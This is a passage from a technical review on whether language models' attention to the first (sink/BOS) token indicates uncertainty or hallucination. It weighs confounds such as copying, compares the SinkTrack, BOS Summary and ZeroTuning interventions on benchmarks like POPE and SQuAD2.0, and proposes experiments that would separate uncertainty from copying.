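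These results also affect which positions to measure. The usual average over an answer's attention rows starts at the position just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token. When Kumaran and colleagues changed the vector at that position, stated confidence did not change. The average also leaves out the row for the newline after the answer. A head at the newline might default to the first token of the sequence when it detects little support in the answer, but nobody appears to have tested this.

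### What else differs between right and wrong answers?

Even a difference that has nothing to do with uncertainty could make first-token attention look informative. Each of the main possibilities needs its own control:

| Rival explanation | How it could create a signal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Attention is split among more tokens in longer texts | Compare right and wrong answers of similar length |
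| Position | Errors may come later in a response | Compare tokens at the same generation step |
| Question type | Some subjects are harder and also use different heads | Sample several answers per question and compare right with wrong ones |
| Prompt format | A template changes the first token, the other sinks and how well the model follows instructions | Keep the template fixed, then repeat with others, and count invalid answers separately |
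| Copying | Right answers may appear in the prompt more often | Compare copied answers only with copied ones, and the rest with the rest |

Van Dijk's controls, for example, covered the length of the text but not whether the model could copy the answer.

Copying is the hardest of these to rule out because it is the most plausible mechanism. The copying head in the earlier example gives the first token 0.05 of its attention if the answer is in the passage and 0.80 if it is not. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are in the passage, the head's AUROC for errors is 0.75. But the AUROC is 0.5 within the copied answers and within the others, so the head would be detecting copying rather than uncertainty.

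Controls can conflict, since comparing answers to the same question may mean comparing answers of different lengths. A regression that includes attention, length, position and output entropy can apply these controls together, provided that right and wrong answers have overlapping values of each variable.

### Changing what the first token contains

Controls can rule out other explanations, but showing what first-token attention does requires an intervention. Binkowski and colleagues describe their evidence for SinkProbe as correlational. Two methods from 2026 intervene on the first token's vector, which normally contains nothing about the prompt.

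*SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026, ICLR) writes information from the prompt into the BOS marker. The first version replaced the marker's value vector with an average of the prompt's features, and the model produced meaningless text. In the final version, while the model processes the prompt, the marker attends to the features of the image or the prompt instead of to itself at every fifth layer. All other tokens attend as usual.

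SinkTrack was tested on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture and so measures how often a model reports objects that are not there. SinkTrack raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 64.6% for the better of two ordinary prompts. In three other models, the gain was only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

The method's largest reported gain on text depends on a weak baseline. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 79.8%. But the model scored 58.2% when prompted to reason step by step. When it answered directly, it already scored 78.7%.

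*BOS Summary*, from November 2026, makes a simpler change. At one layer, during the pass over the prompt, it lifts the causal mask for the first token so that it can attend to the whole prompt. The first token's vector then depends on the input. By comparing this vector with the average vector of each prompt's other tokens, the researchers could pick the right prompt out of 500 up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, against 0.2% for guessing.

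The same paper tested both methods on POPE, in each case with a step-by-step prompt. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.9 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

Neither method consistently reduced hallucination in this comparison. Each had the highest accuracy in one model, and an ordinary prompt did best in the other two. On two other image benchmarks, MMStar and M3CoT, BOS Summary beat the strongest alternative in all four models by 0.7 to 2.6 points. On M3CoT, which requires multi-step reasoning, SinkTrack did not improve on the step-by-step prompt in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (62.7% versus 63.0%). The original SinkTrack paper reported a gain of 22.8 points, but its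 step-by-step baseline was only 44.1%.

### Why this does not isolate the attention weight

A head's output can be divided into two parts:

o = αv + (1 − α)r

Here α is the first token's share of attention, v is its value vector, and r is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The first-token hypothesis is about α. SinkTrack changes v, but α was almost identical before and after the change. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, α stayed between 0.56 and 0.61 at the steps measured over 1,024 generated tokens.

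SinkTrack shows that accuracy can change while first-token attention does not. This is evidence against treating α as a direct measure of how likely a model is to be wrong. However, α may still correlate with errors in unmodified models, because an intervention can break a correlation that normally holds.

BOS Summary changes v and α together. Once the first token carries information about the prompt, its keys in later layers also change, and it receives less attention. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the lost attention moved to the image in the Gemma models, while in Qwen3-VL it moved almost entirely to the question and instructions.

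Qwen3-VL had the larger attention shift but the smaller improvement. Its average score was 1.4 points above the best alternative, while Llama's was 3.6 points above. This is evidence against the shift causing the improvement, although the two models were evaluated on different tests. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of what the first token contains from the effect of how much attention it gets.

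### Changing only how much attention it gets

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, come much closer to isolating the weight. They multiply the first token's attention weight a by a factor γ and rescale all the weights to sum to 1:

a′ = γa / (γa + 1 − a)

If γ is 1.5, a weight of 0.60 becomes 0.69, and if γ is 0.5, it becomes 0.43. The other tokens keep their relative shares. The first token's own vector stays the same in every layer because its attention to itself is 1 before and after the change. The other tokens' vectors change in later layers, but only because of the new weights.

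In Llama-3.1-8B, increasing attention to the first token helped the model judge whether movie reviews were positive (the SST-2 dataset), but reducing it helped the model answer yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and solve logic problems (LogiQA). Setting γ to 1.5 in one head at a time improved accuracy for some heads and lowered it for others.

The change also affected uncertainty. As γ increased, average predictive entropy fell and then rose, reaching its minimum close to the setting with the highest accuracy. Han and colleagues could therefore choose γ without labels by minimizing entropy. This raised average accuracy on five datasets from 59.0% to 67.0%, compared with 67.5% when they chose γ using labels.

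First-token attention can therefore affect uncertainty, but the direction of the effect varies. Increasing this attention made the model more certain on the movie reviews, which is the opposite of the effect expected under version (a) of the hypothesis, while reducing it made the model more certain on the yes-or-no questions.

The researchers also grouped the model's errors on movie reviews by its original confidence. ZeroTuning corrected over 80% of the errors made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of the most confident errors. This suggests that the attention weight is more closely related to uncertainty than to error itself. But almost any disturbance is more likely to change a close decision than a confident one, and with only two valid labels, changing a wrong answer often makes it right.

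Prompt format also complicates the result, because some errors were invalid answers, such as "neutral" when the model had to choose "positive" or "negative". For one review ("a good piece of work more often than not"), increasing γ changed the answer from "neutral" to "negative" and then to the correct "positive". Entropy had a separate minimum for each answer, so the lowest entropy did not reliably indicate the correct one. The link between entropy and accuracy held for averages over a dataset, but a hallucination warning has to work for individual answers.

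These tasks are not hallucination benchmarks, but *BOS Summary* also tested a version of ZeroTuning on POPE, with the same γ in every head. Compared with the step-by-step prompt alone, accuracy changed by −0.5 to +0.8 points across the four models. Changing the weight therefore had little effect on invented objects on POPE, although using the same γ throughout could hide opposite effects in different heads.

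Other interventions concern sinks in general. Su and colleagues describe methods that reduce hallucination in image models. Some move attention from sinks to the picture, while others preserve sinks or give them a new use. *KVSmooth* notes that work on suppressing sinks does not explain why they would cause hallucinations.

### Some idle heads make a model more confident

When a head defaults to the first token, the effect depends on what the head would otherwise have added. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured each head's contribution in GPT-2 by subtracting one head's output at a time from the final scores. Most heads lowered predictive entropy, but a few "negative" heads raised it and made the model less overconfident. A rise in first-token attention should therefore make the model's predictions less certain if it occurs in a typical head and more certain if it occurs in a negative head.

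*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes another way that models regulate confidence. Some units in the last layer, called entropy neurons, make a model less confident while rarely changing its preferred token. They lengthen the final vector in directions that barely affect the output, and the rescaling step that follows shrinks all the scores. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers this to 0.73, but the first token is still more likely.

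The researchers forced copying heads in GPT-2 Small to attend only to the BOS marker, and the activity of one entropy neuron fell. That drop alone would make the model more confident, but the heads also stopped promoting the token they would have copied, which would make it less confident. The intervention both removes a head's attention to the match and increases its attention to the marker, so it cannot show which change affected the neuron.

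### Changing the uncertainty instead

These experiments change the first token or the attention it gets and observe the effect on the model. The hypothesis also needs evidence in the other direction, that making a model less sure raises its first-token attention. Two comparisons could separate uncertainty from copying:

1. Ask a question the model reliably answers from memory, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a passage of the same length that does not. The model should be sure both times. If first-token attention in copying heads is higher without the answer, it follows copying, not uncertainty.
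2. Ask about an invented person, once with a passage that gives a single birth year twice and once with a passage that gives two different years. The copying heads have a match in both, but the model should be less sure when the years conflict. If first-token attention rises then, a missing match cannot explain it.

No published study appears to have made either comparison while measuring first-token attention.
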